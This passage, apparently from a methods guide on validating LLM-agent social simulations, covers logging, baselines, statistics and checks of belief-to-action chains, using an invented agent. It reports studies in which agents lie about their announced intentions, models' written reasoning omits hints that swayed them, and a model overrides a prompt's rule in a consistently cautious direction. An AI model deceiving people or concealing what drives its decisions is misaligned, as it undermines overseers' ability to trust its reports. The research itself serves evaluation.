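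*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) gives a smaller example. It rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly pair off and earn points for choosing the same letter. When the model made a first choice with no history, it picked M over Q 68% of the time, yet only 7 of 20 groups settled on M. That result could arise by chance if the groups had no preference, but it's hard to reconcile with the 68%.

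The second reason is the environment. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that recommendation algorithms, moderation and other rules often drive collective outcomes more than conversation does. An apology can't calm Lin if it never appears in Lin's feed. A simulation with excellent agents but the wrong feed algorithm would misestimate the apology's effect, and checking Lin's reasoning would not reveal the error.

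### What to log

Modellers have long described agent-based simulations with the ODD protocol, a template meant to give enough detail for someone else to rebuild the model. It covers rules of behaviour but not prompts. Downes and colleagues extend it with five blocks for the agent's architecture, its identity, the language model and its settings, each LLM call, and validation. For every call, the researcher documents the inputs, how the program turns them into text, and how it turns the answer into an action.

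Such a document describes how the simulation works in general. To check particular decisions, the program also has to save what happened each time:

| What to save | In Lin's case | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact model version, provider and date | A dated version, not a name that the provider can point at a newer model | A rerun next month may otherwise use a different model |
| Full prompt, as sent | Persona, memories, instructions, and posts in the order shown | Nobody can judge or reword Lin's situation without it |
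| State before and after each step | Old and new beliefs, emotions before and after fading, desires, intention | Coherence is a relation between steps |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), token limit, seed if available | They affect how often Lin decides differently on the same input |
| Raw answer, retries and failures | The text before the program extracted an action from it | A technical failure can look like a choice |
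| Action and target | Short comment, with the post's permanent ID | "Post 3" may be a different post after reordering |

The row on failures is easy to neglect. In POSIM an empty list means that Lin does nothing. If a program also returned an empty list whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, a method with messier output would seem to produce less active agents. Researchers have to count the unreadable answers to know whether their way of handling them affects the results. In their rebuilt game, Downes and colleagues found 127 in about 32,000 calls, or 0.4%, so their choice hardly mattered.

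Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and asked whether an independent programmer could rebuild the main LLM call without guessing. None of the papers described the call fully. They left 77% of the relevant details about building prompts and handling answers at least partly unspecified, and 93% of the papers gave no failure rate. Papers with policy claims described their calls less completely than papers with mechanism claims (0.72 against 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2), even though policy claims require fuller description. These figures are a rough guide because one person rated the papers and the groups are small.

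The experiment by Downes and colleagues shows that a programmer who overlooked one instruction in the original game would have reported a different phenomenon. That instruction asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When the team told the model that it was the player, all 20 groups settled on M instead of 7, and they did so three times faster. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than the original models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

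The checklist also requires a record for every model used in the study, including any judge. POSIM does not name its judge, so it would fail the first item.

### Comparisons that isolate the architecture

Suppose a researcher wants to show that separate belief, desire and intention calls make Lin a better simulated person. Two duller explanations have to go first: a better model, or simply more text and computation. POSIM's four methods (two kinds of direct prompting, chain-of-thought and Social-BDI) deal with these only in part. A fuller set of comparisons would look like this, with the same personas, feeds, memories and settings throughout:

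| Compare the three-call BDI agent with | What a difference would show |
| --- | --- |
| The same model answering directly in one call | The whole package helps, for whatever reason |
| The same model in three calls of similar total length that draft, revise and publish a comment | The belief, desire and intention steps help beyond the extra computation |
| The same model working through the same steps in one call, at similar length | Splitting the steps into separate calls helps |
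| A simple program that picks actions as often as the real user used to | The LLM adds something over past habits |

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the model, the researcher has to run each method on each model. In an invented example, direct prompting scores 0.48 for personality on a small model and 0.60 on a larger one, while the BDI agent scores 0.66 and 0.68. The architecture's advantage is 0.18 on the small model and 0.08 on the larger one. Comparing the BDI agent on the larger model with direct prompting on the small one would give a difference of 0.20, but direct prompting gains 0.12 of that just by moving to the larger model.

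Matching output length also helps keep a judge from rewarding longer records. Another remedy is to score every method a second time using only Lin's public comments, likes and reposts. This second score leaves out chain completeness, which needs no judge.

Another useful comparison is a deliberately stupid agent, such as the one that posts "Show us the kitchen" whatever it reads. If the elaborate agent can't score higher than that on a measure, a high score on that measure is weak evidence of good decisions.

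### Agents that recognise the experiment

Human volunteers sometimes behave as they think the experimenter wants. The risk is larger with LLMs because they are trained on the textbooks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 576 simulations in *The PIMMUR Principles*, which is named after six requirements for valid simulations. They showed the published instructions to six models and asked them to identify the experiment and its expected result. Three LLMs judged the answers, which had to name the phenomenon and describe its mechanism correctly.

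In the September 2026 version of the study, six models (Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash) succeeded in 65.2% of cases on average. The January 2026 version reported 47.6% for 34 papers and an older group of models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3). The sample of simulations also changed, so the rise may not be due only to the newer models.

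The models identified 84% of experiments on conformity and 73% of those on how information and misinformation spread. They identified only 25% of simulations of open-ended societies, where agents have many things to do and the prompts contain fewer clues.

Zhou and colleagues reran a simulation of friendships and enmities that tested a theory summed up by "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original design, which told agents who was whose friend, 60.7% of groups of three fitted the theory, and agents often cited it by name in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. Recognising the theory probably explains part of the difference, but the new design also gave the agents personalities and made the relationships harder to see, so we can't confidently attribute the whole drop to recognition.

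A related problem is a prompt that asks for the result. Zhou and colleagues reran a fake-news simulation whose prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that sentence, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. POSIM's belief prompt also lists confirmation bias and herd mentality. Zhou and colleagues accept such instructions when the programmed trait is part of what the researcher set out to study, but researchers should not then present the herding as emergent. In the agent checks, some of Lin's coherence may come from following these instructions, and a run without them would show how much.

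Testing for recognition takes little effort. The researcher gives Lin's exact prompt to the same model in a fresh conversation and asks what the study is about and what its expected result is. The test should cover every method in the comparison, since the prompts for a three-call agent with fields labelled "desire" may reveal more about the study than a single request for a comment. A correct guess shows only that the model could recognise the study when asked, so it makes sense to also search the reasoning logs for mentions of theories or experiments, which would suggest that recognition affected Lin's actions.

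There's no good way yet to remove information a model has already learned. Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on old texts, which would contain nothing about later experiments but would also contain nothing about Weibo.

### How often the same input gives a different decision

The repeat-run disagreement follows from how likely the agent is to take each action. Suppose that in one fixed situation Lin comments with probability 0.7, likes with probability 0.2 and scrolls past with probability 0.1. If two runs are independent, they both produce a comment with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance of two likes is 0.04, and of two scrolls 0.01. The runs therefore agree with probability 0.54 and disagree with probability 0.46. In general, with $p_i$ as the probability of action $i$, the disagreement is

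$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Nearly half of all pairs of decisions made from the same prompt differ, even though Lin has a clear favourite. So if a paraphrase changed 46% of Lin's decisions, that would not be evidence of sensitivity to wording.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so the researcher runs the same input $n$ times and counts. If action $i$ occurs $n_i$ times, the share of pairs that disagree is

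$$\hat{D} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{n_i(n_i - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten runs produce seven comments, two likes and one scroll. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 21 + 1 = 22 agree and 23 differ, so the estimated probability that two runs differ is 23/45, or 0.51. Putting the observed shares into the first formula would give 0.46. That calculation counts each run as agreeing with itself, so with ten runs its result is too low, on average, by a tenth of the true value.

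The measured disagreement depends heavily on what counts as a "different decision". If Lin's comments split evenly between two posts, and the researcher counts which post Lin comments on as part of the decision, the probabilities become 0.35, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1, and the disagreement rises to about 0.71. Any later comparison has to use the same definition.

The researcher should also calculate the disagreement separately for each situation and then average the results. An agent that always comments on the accusation and always scrolls past a recipe is perfectly predictable, but pooling the two situations would give a disagreement of 0.5.

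Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero because of how the provider's servers group and route requests, and Downes and colleagues ask researchers to document this variation. More importantly, researchers need to measure the disagreement between repeated answers under the settings used in the actual simulation, so that it describes the agent as it runs there. Stored answers can hide this disagreement, because a program that returns a saved reply to a repeated prompt will give the same answer every time.

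### Why 6,000 decisions are not 6,000 observations

POSIM's test had 500 agents and 12 rounds, which makes 6,000 decisions per method if every agent acted in every round. Error margins that treat these decisions as independent would likely be too narrow. An agent that is in character in round 1 is probably in character in round 2, so its second score adds less information than a score from a new agent would.

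Say each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores from the same agent have correlation $\rho$. Over $m$ rounds there are $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ to add up, so the variance of one agent's average is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

With $N$ independent agents, the variance of the overall average is this divided by $N$. Independent scores would need a sample of size $N_{\text{eff}}$ to be equally precise, where

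$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 decisions give only as much precision as 6,000 / 6.5, or about 920, independent observations. Error margins calculated as if all 6,000 were independent are too narrow by a factor of 2.5. Adding rounds barely helps, since even 100 rounds would raise the effective number of observations only to 990, and it can never exceed 1,000. Doubling the number of agents doubles the effective number. Long runs are still necessary for studying drift.

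A simple way to account for this is to average each agent's scores first and then treat the agents as the observations. That works if the agents ran separately, each with a prepared feed. If they read each other's posts, the agents aren't independent either, because one viral comment can influence all of them. If the correlation between the averages of any two agents in a run is only 0.02, the same formula gives 500 / (1 + 499 × 0.02), so 500 agents provide about as much evidence about what would happen in another run as 46 independent agents would. Adding agents to the run could never raise that number above 50.

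For claims about interacting agents, the run is the safer unit of analysis. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times with different seeds and counted each run once, while Ji and colleagues ran each condition five times. Most of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed used a single run, which the two reviewers connect with cost. They priced a simulation of 100,000 short calls at \$5 on OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025 and \$100 on the more capable GPT-4.1. Thirty runs in each of two conditions would have cost \$300 or \$6,000, and more with prompts as long as Lin's. A researcher who can't afford that many runs of a whole society can still test separate agents properly, as long as the claim is only about individual agents.

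## Checking from the logs that each step follows from the one before

A program first confirms that the log contains every step of the agent's decision. A researcher then reads the steps in order and marks any that doesn't follow from the one before. The completeness check comes first because a researcher may fill in a missing step with something sensible.

Both passes deal only with what the agent wrote. Testing whether the written reasons cause the action takes experiments. The record may also lack the model's best information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that beliefs decoded from a model's internal states were usually more accurate than those it output when prompted for them.

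### Is every step there?

For each round of Lin's log, the program checks that:

- the log contains the posts Lin saw
- the belief differs from the previous round's, or carries an explicit mark that Lin kept it
- the log lists at least one desire, with its strength
- the intention names an action and a target
- the log names the final action and its target, or records a decision to do nothing

The mark for a kept belief is easy to leave out. Without it, identical text in two rounds could mean that Lin read the news and did not change belief, or that the update failed and the program copied the old text.

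*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 questions that a full record of an agent's mental states should answer. Several are good for checking that a record is complete, such as which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and when each state arose. A simple way to make these questions answerable is to give every belief, desire and intention an ID, and have each step list the IDs of the states it is based on. If Lin's intention cites desire d2 and there is no d2, a program can detect the error without interpreting the text.

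This only works if each step has its own field. Ji and colleagues used an intention prompt that requires the agent to state whom to engage, what to do and how this advances its desires, all in a single string. A program can't reliably check whether that string contains all three parts.

As with unreadable answers, the log has to show when an action wasn't the agent's own choice. *GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of a Japanese city, records the options an agent had, its answer, whether the answer passed validation, and any fallback. If a day's plan turns out to be impossible, the program sends the agent home until the next planning point.

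A simulator can change most of its agents' plans before executing them. *AIvilization v0* (2026) compared the actions agents planned with those the simulator approved, over 10,149 planning episodes. Depending on the task, the simulator changed the planned actions in 91% to 100% of an average agent's episodes. Many of the changes were additions, such as walking to the right place first. But when the task was to make computer chips as efficiently as possible, the simulator kept only 40% of the planned actions. Anyone comparing intentions with executed actions in that task would wrongly attribute the simulator's changes to the agents.

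### Four links, and who can check them

| Link | What a program can check | What a reader has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception to belief | The belief cites posts that were in this round's feed | Whether Lin could reasonably conclude this from those posts |
| Belief to desire | Every strong desire cites a current belief | Whether someone who believed this would want that |
| Desire to intention | The intention serves a desire rated high, not one rated very low | Whether the plan would help to satisfy the desire |
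| Intention to action | The action and target match the plan | Whether the comment does what Lin planned, allowing for irony |

A step can follow from the previous one without being the only possible next step. If Lin thinks the restaurant chain is lying, Lin may want an explanation, want to retaliate or want to eat somewhere else. The reader should mark a link as broken only if the step contradicts the one before or is unrelated to it. Some links will be unclear, and it's better to report how many than to force a verdict.

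It also helps to compare each step only with the one directly before it. Otherwise a strange desire counts as three faults, because whoever reads the logs also faults the intention and action it led to. But small shifts at each step can add up to an absurd action, so the reader should finish by checking whether the action makes sense given the belief.

Readers agree much less about inferences than about facts. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two LLM judges reviewed 360 runs. They agreed 87% of the time on the round in which the robots first shared the relevant information. They agreed 80% of the time on whether a failure came from wrong reasoning, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.17. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement.

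People find this hard too. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators looked for the failing step in the logs of multi-agent systems, and all three chose the same step 74% of the time. A second reader should therefore check at least a sample of the decisions.

Strict checks can also flag inconsistencies that aren't there. When Zuppiroli and colleagues added their formal scheme to GPT-4o's prompt, the model flagged a plan to buy water filters while at work as contradictory, which it had not done without the scheme. They count this as an improvement, but people often order things while at work.

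The wording of the reader's task also matters. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some of the faults left the final reply unchanged. An LLM judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply flagged runs with these faults 69 percentage points more often than the clean originals. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. So the instructions should name each of Lin's four links and tell the reader to check it.

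### Two rounds of Lin's log

Here are two invented rounds from the restaurant dispute:

| Step | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Post 41: the chain says it cooks everything fresh. Post 42: a former cook shows sauce arriving in bags | Post 57: the chain offers kitchen tours on Saturday, by appointment |
| Belief | b4: "They're lying, at least about the sauces" (from 41 and 42) | b5: "They'll only show us a kitchen they've tidied up for visitors" (from 57) |
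| Desire | d4: get information, very high (from b4) | d5: show support for the company, very high (from b5) |
| Intention | i4: ask under post 41 which dishes arrive ready-made (serves d4) | i5: thank the chain under post 57 (serves d5) |
| Action | Short comment on 41: "So which dishes come in a bag?" | Short comment on 57: "Thank you for being so open with us" |

In round 4, each step follows from the one before. The former cook's photo supports the belief, someone who suspects a lie would want to know more, and a direct question is a sensible way to find out.

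Round 5 also passes the program's checks. Every field is present, the IDs match, the intention serves the strongest desire, and the comment is under the right post. The reader accepts the first link, because a suspicious person could well expect a staged tour. But that expectation gives Lin no reason to support the company, so the link from belief to desire fails. The last two links are valid, since thanking the company is a way of showing support and the comment does thank it.

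The comment alone could be read as sarcasm, but the recorded desire rules that out, which is a good reason to keep the intermediate steps. The link would also hold if the log gave a reason for the desire, for example that Lin's sister works in one of the kitchens and is afraid of losing her job.

### An average hides the break

If each sound link scores 1 and each broken link scores 0, Lin gets 4 out of 4 in round 4 and 3 out of 4 in round 5. One of its two decisions makes no sense, but the average of 7/8, or 87.5%, makes Lin look like a good agent with occasional lapses.

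Suppose this pattern continues for many rounds, and compare Lin with two other agents that have the same average:

| Agent | Failure rate of each link, in order | Average link score | Decisions with at least one break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin, who breaks the belief-to-desire link every other round | 0%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 87.5% | 50% |
| An agent whose links fail independently | 12.5% each | 87.5% | 41% |
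| An agent whose links all fail together, in one round out of eight | 12.5% each | 87.5% | 12.5% |

A link's failure rate is the number of times it broke divided by the number of times the reader could judge it. Lin's rates point to the prompt that produces desires. The last column is also necessary, because the other two agents have identical rates but one makes more than three times as many unsound decisions as the other. If links fail independently, the share of unbroken chains is the product of the links' success rates, here $0.875^4 = 0.59$. Even if each of the four links held 95% of the time, 19% of decisions would contain a break.

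Researchers who check mathematical reasoning have faced the same problem. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) counts a chain of reasoning as correct only if every step is correct. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that the lowest step score indicated whether a solution was valid much better than the average score did.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) found hardly any difference between using the lowest score, the average and the product. But it used the scores to help a model reach the right answer, which only requires them to favour the better attempts. A researcher trying to repair Lin has to know which step failed to follow from the one before.

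When a decision is judged by its lowest link score, one misjudged link can make a sound decision fail. Failure rates are less sensitive to such errors because they pool many decisions, but finding rare breaks means reading many logs. Even if a link never breaks in 100 decisions, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.6%.

### Where the chain breaks in poker

Lin's comment in round 5 matched the intention perfectly, but the fault was in an earlier step. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found a similar pattern in Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable move to compare with the agent's.

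The calculation compares equity, which is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand, with pot odds, which are the price of staying in as a share of the pot after the player pays it. If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, and a player whose chance of winning is higher than that gains on average by staying in. Wang's program estimated equity from 500 simulations per decision. Its reference move was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, call (pay to stay in) if equity was less than 0.05 above them, and raise otherwise.

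Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands, with one model in all four seats. Some of the agents had to reason, state their decision on a line of its own, and then enter an action for the program to carry out. Wang compared the stated decision with the action in two ways, by reading the decision line and by searching the free text for phrases like "should raise" and taking the last one. The share of cases in which decision and action disagreed depended enormously on the method:

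| Model | Decision taken from free text | Decision taken from its own line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Almost no text to search | 1.4% |

The phrase search did badly because agents mention options they then reject, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

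Haiku's two figures probably come from different sets of hands, which makes them harder to compare. The published error margins imply about 200 decisions for the phrase search and 1,900 for the decision line. Gemini's figures are consistent with a single set, though, and show nearly the same drop. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), which used coordination games, also reports a low rate, with honest agents' actions contradicting their stated intentions in 29 of 12,600 records (0.2%).

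Keyword searches for contradictions may go wrong in the same way, because an agent that weighs two options properly will often say something in favour of both. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) counted an explanation as self-contradictory if it contained statements in favour of both waiting and eating. The rate rose from 0.43% among explanations with the fewest causal, conditional and contrasting words to 1.89% among those with the most, and the paper concludes from this that more reasoning goes with more inconsistency.

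Wang then looked further up the chain. Haiku played another 150 hands and wrote four labelled lines before each action, giving its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Of the 1,928 complete responses, 62.1% matched the reference move. Wang could interpret 653 of the 731 errors:

- **Bad inputs (37.8%):** Haiku's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15.
- **Misapplied rule (33.4%):** Haiku gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then made a decision that didn't follow from them.
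- **Borderline cases (28.8%):** the numbers were close to a threshold.

In one of the misapplications, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it had just written down, it should have raised with any equity above 0.217. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

The 33.4% is a share of the errors, so it can't be used as a link failure rate. The 218 misapplications were 11.3% of all complete responses. Even that may be too low, since Wang looked for misapplications only among decisions that differed from the reference move.

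In 99.5% of the 218, Haiku was more cautious than the rule, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. On average, its equity was 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so most of these decisions weren't close. Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats. Agents given this instruction misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for agents at the same table without it. Haiku could evidently follow the rule more often than it did by default.

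The 99.5% result shows that Haiku overrode the prompt's rule in one direction, but it is weaker evidence of a general bias towards caution. The rule is crude. When staying in is free, the pot odds are 0, so the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, even though a good player would often decline. Raising is also the boldest move available, so every departure from a required raise counts as cautious. If the rule required a raise most of the time, most errors could only have been cautious.

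DeepSeek-Reasoner most often failed at a different step, estimating equity. Misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of its interpretable errors and occurred in only 3.1% of its complete responses. About 38% of its responses lacked a complete answer, so these figures are less certain than Haiku's.

### From the card table to the comment thread

Wang's method carries over to social simulations better than the numbers do. Any agent can state its decision in a separate field, and researchers can count the failures at each link and record their direction. If Lin's failures nearly always make Lin more polite than the recorded beliefs and desires suggest, the simulated thread will be too polite as well. Researchers can also adapt the mechanical instruction by telling Lin to act on the strongest desire without softening it, then checking whether failures become rarer.

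Failure rates depend on the situation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had agents in six kinds of game make a private plan, announce an intention and then act. The same model departed from its announcements between 0% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the game.

That study also shows why public statements are the wrong thing to compare with actions in a social setting. In the games with the most deception, agents had already planned privately to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. Those agents were lying, and their actions were consistent with their private plans. Sometimes a mismatch comes only from the agent's wording. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude described a round as cooperation when both players had chosen option A, although A was the uncooperative option.

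Caution doesn't seem to be a general rule either. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) put four models in charge of an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion. Each week, the agent had to write down its reasons before the simulation advanced. The models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but often responded badly. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and still ordered nothing, because it was relying on 104 units in transit that were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by placing orders for 80 units when customers bought about 20 a week.

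Results can be a misleading measure of such failures. When port congestion lasted for weeks, stock ran out in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly named a problem. But Deb and Krishnan warn that severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand, and that a shortage can stem from an order placed weeks earlier. Similarly, Lin may ask a well-reasoned question and get no answer.

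The biggest difference from poker is that no formula gives the right response to an evasive restaurant chain. Researchers can partly solve this problem by designing situations in which the agent's knowledge determines what it should do.

### Social scenes with an expected action

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 short scenes in Concordia, a simulation framework in which an LLM acts as "Game Master" and works out the consequences of each action. Every scene has two characters and ends with a remark that one could take literally or not, such as "Can you open the window?" The window's handle is broken, and what the listener should do depends on who knows this:

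| Who knows about the handle | Expected response |
| --- | --- |
| Only the listener | Treat the remark as a request, and explain that the window won't open |
| Only the speaker | Treat it as a request, and try to open the window |
| Both, and each knows that the other knows | Treat it as a real question about whether the window still opens |

GPT-4o-mini played the characters and chose from four actions, and Lombardi and Lenci compared its choice with the expected one. Accuracy was low in all five versions of the task. Spelling out what the characters knew about each other's knowledge made no consistent difference. The task directly tests whether actions fit beliefs, without needing a judge. But it covers several steps at once, so a wrong choice doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the remark or understood it and acted badly. Some of the expected responses are also debatable, since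 many people would try a broken handle anyway.

Lombardi and Lenci also had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the consequences fitted the scene and the action. The template calls for marks from 1 to 5 on social understanding, appropriateness, insight, completeness and fit with the attempted action, followed by a single overall rating. The highest average was 2.11. This score measures the step from an action to its effects, which comes after the agent's decision, so it evaluates the Game Master more than the characters. The same model produced the effects and rated them, which Lombardi and Lenci acknowledge is circular, although two human annotators checked the ratings.

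One likely cause, found in the logs, was that the Game Master summarised events before working out the effects, and the summary sometimes left out a belief that mattered. Any simulation that condenses an agent's memory between steps could have the same fault, which is another reason to log the state before and after each step.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the design is easy to reuse. Suppose a friend asks Lin to share a video of a filthy kitchen. In one version, Lin has already read that the video shows a different restaurant, and in the other, Lin has no reason to doubt it. If the agent playing Lin shares the video with the same angry caption in both versions, it isn't using what it knows.

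### Rounds in which nothing happens

A log of comments and reposts leaves out the times Lin nearly wrote something. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) gives the example of a teenager who drafts a post about a bad day, remembers that two friends tend to pass things on, and deletes it. Another teenager never thinks of posting. Neither posts anything, but only the first would be helped by better control over who sees a post.

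Kim and Boggust propose keeping the scenario, the reasoning and the action together and checking whether the three fit. Their position paper has no experiment, so nobody knows yet how well agents would do. For Lin, this check means sampling silent rounds too. "I don't care about noodles" and "I'd love to ask, but my boss follows me" are both coherent reasons to scroll past. Silence after "I have to get an answer today" contradicts the reasoning, and a researcher who reads only the rounds with comments will miss it.

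They want the reasoning not only to be coherent but also to match what members of the simulated population would say in that situation, which makes it a question of validation. They ask researchers to keep the records so that the people concerned can dispute them. How to measure the match is still an open question. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, made a start with 94 people who explained their reactions to three sunscreens. They found that simulated reasons often sounded plausible but repeated the product description instead of the person's own reasons for buying or refusing.

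## Testing whether stated beliefs govern what the agent does

A log can be coherent even if the recorded belief didn't affect the action. Suppose Lin reads the accusation, records the belief "They're hiding how they cook" and comments "Then show us the kitchen". The model may have written that comment because similar comments are common in threads about food scandals, and those threads would also suggest the belief. Lin might then have posted the same comment with a different belief in the log, or with none.

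POSIM's agents write down their beliefs before they act, so a stated belief can't be a justification made up after the comment was written. But the belief and the comment can still have a common cause, such as the persona, the feed or what the model has learned about how people usually write.

Besides reading the log, a researcher can ask for Lin's beliefs in advance and see whether they predict what Lin does, change one belief and see whether the action changes as it should, or compare Lin's reasons with those of real people in the same situation. Changing a belief is the only one of these that directly tests whether the belief affects the action. A stated belief can predict an action because both have the same cause, and an agent could give humanlike reasons without acting on them.

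### What written reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They added a bias to the prompt, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always A. The bias swayed the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied models trained to reason at length. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that those models acknowledged a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it.

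Newer results depend a lot on where researchers look and how they score. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a hint had influenced the model's answer. The hint was mentioned in the model's thinking in 87.8% of these cases, but in the visible answer in only 32.8%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), an LLM judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a different automatic classifier rated 82.6% as faithful. If the model behind Lin thinks before it fills in the belief and desire fields, that thinking is worth saving too, because the fields may leave out what influenced the decision.

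An agent may also settle on an action well before it states one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. In the median decision, the preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated its choice in words, its preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier.

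A good part of the later reasoning may therefore be checking or justification. But the earlier part did more than justify a choice already made. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, and in the first tenth of the reasoning the model gave its eventual choice a probability of only 0.35.

### Asking for beliefs in advance

Asking people what they believe can change what they do next, which is a known problem in human experiments. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this problem with LLMs by asking for the belief and the action in separate contexts. In a simulation, the researcher can copy the agent's complete state, question the copy, and let the original act without having seen the question.

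The copy should include any reasoning the agent has written. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. An agent like Lin should therefore be copied after the belief step, or the copy may report a belief that the acting agent doesn't share.

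Researchers can also easily ask about a belief that implies nothing about the action. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that commercial models endorsed with their choices in concrete scenarios. The probability of following a principle shifted between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But one of the general questions asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and the scenario then casts the model as Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model could believe that most people put looks first and have Peter choose the woman who earns more without being inconsistent.

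### The Trust Game

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict the behaviour of the people they play. In the Trust Game, the first player receives \$10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The second player receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B took the role of the first player, using 50 personas that varied in demographic traits and personality scores.

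The team first asked each model how it thought these traits affect trust, for instance which age groups are the most trusting. They then compared the predicted order of the groups with the order of the amounts they sent in the simulation, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups and $d_i$ is the difference between group $i$'s predicted and actual rank. Suppose a model predicts that trust rises with age across four age groups, but the actual order of the middle two is reversed. Two ranks are off by 1, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

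The team also compared effect sizes, because predictions can get the order right and still overstate or understate how much a trait matters. They used eta squared, the share of the variation in the amounts that lies between groups. If two older personas send \$6 and \$8 and two younger ones send \$2 and \$4, the squared deviations from the overall average of \$5 add up to 20. Replacing each amount with its group's average (\$7 or \$3) gives 16, so eta squared is 16/20 = 0.8. If the model's predictions had implied 0.5, the effect-size gap would be 0.3.

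When the question included the rules of the game, the median rank correlation across nine traits was 0.40 for Gemma and the smaller Llama, and 0.50 for the larger Llama. Without the rules, it was 0.80 for Gemma and the smaller Llama, and 0.49 for the larger Llama, so including them didn't help the models predict their own role-play. When asked for dollar amounts instead, all three models overestimated the effect of a persona's openness, with effect-size gaps of at least 0.54.

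These correlations are rough. If a trait has only two values, such as being a US citizen or not, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and a random guess gets a perfect score half the time. When a trait has many values, splitting fifty personas among them also leaves few in each group.

The result still matters for BDI agents because the role-play prompt required every agent to state its belief, desire and intention before naming an amount, yet the agents' behaviour did not match what the model had predicted.

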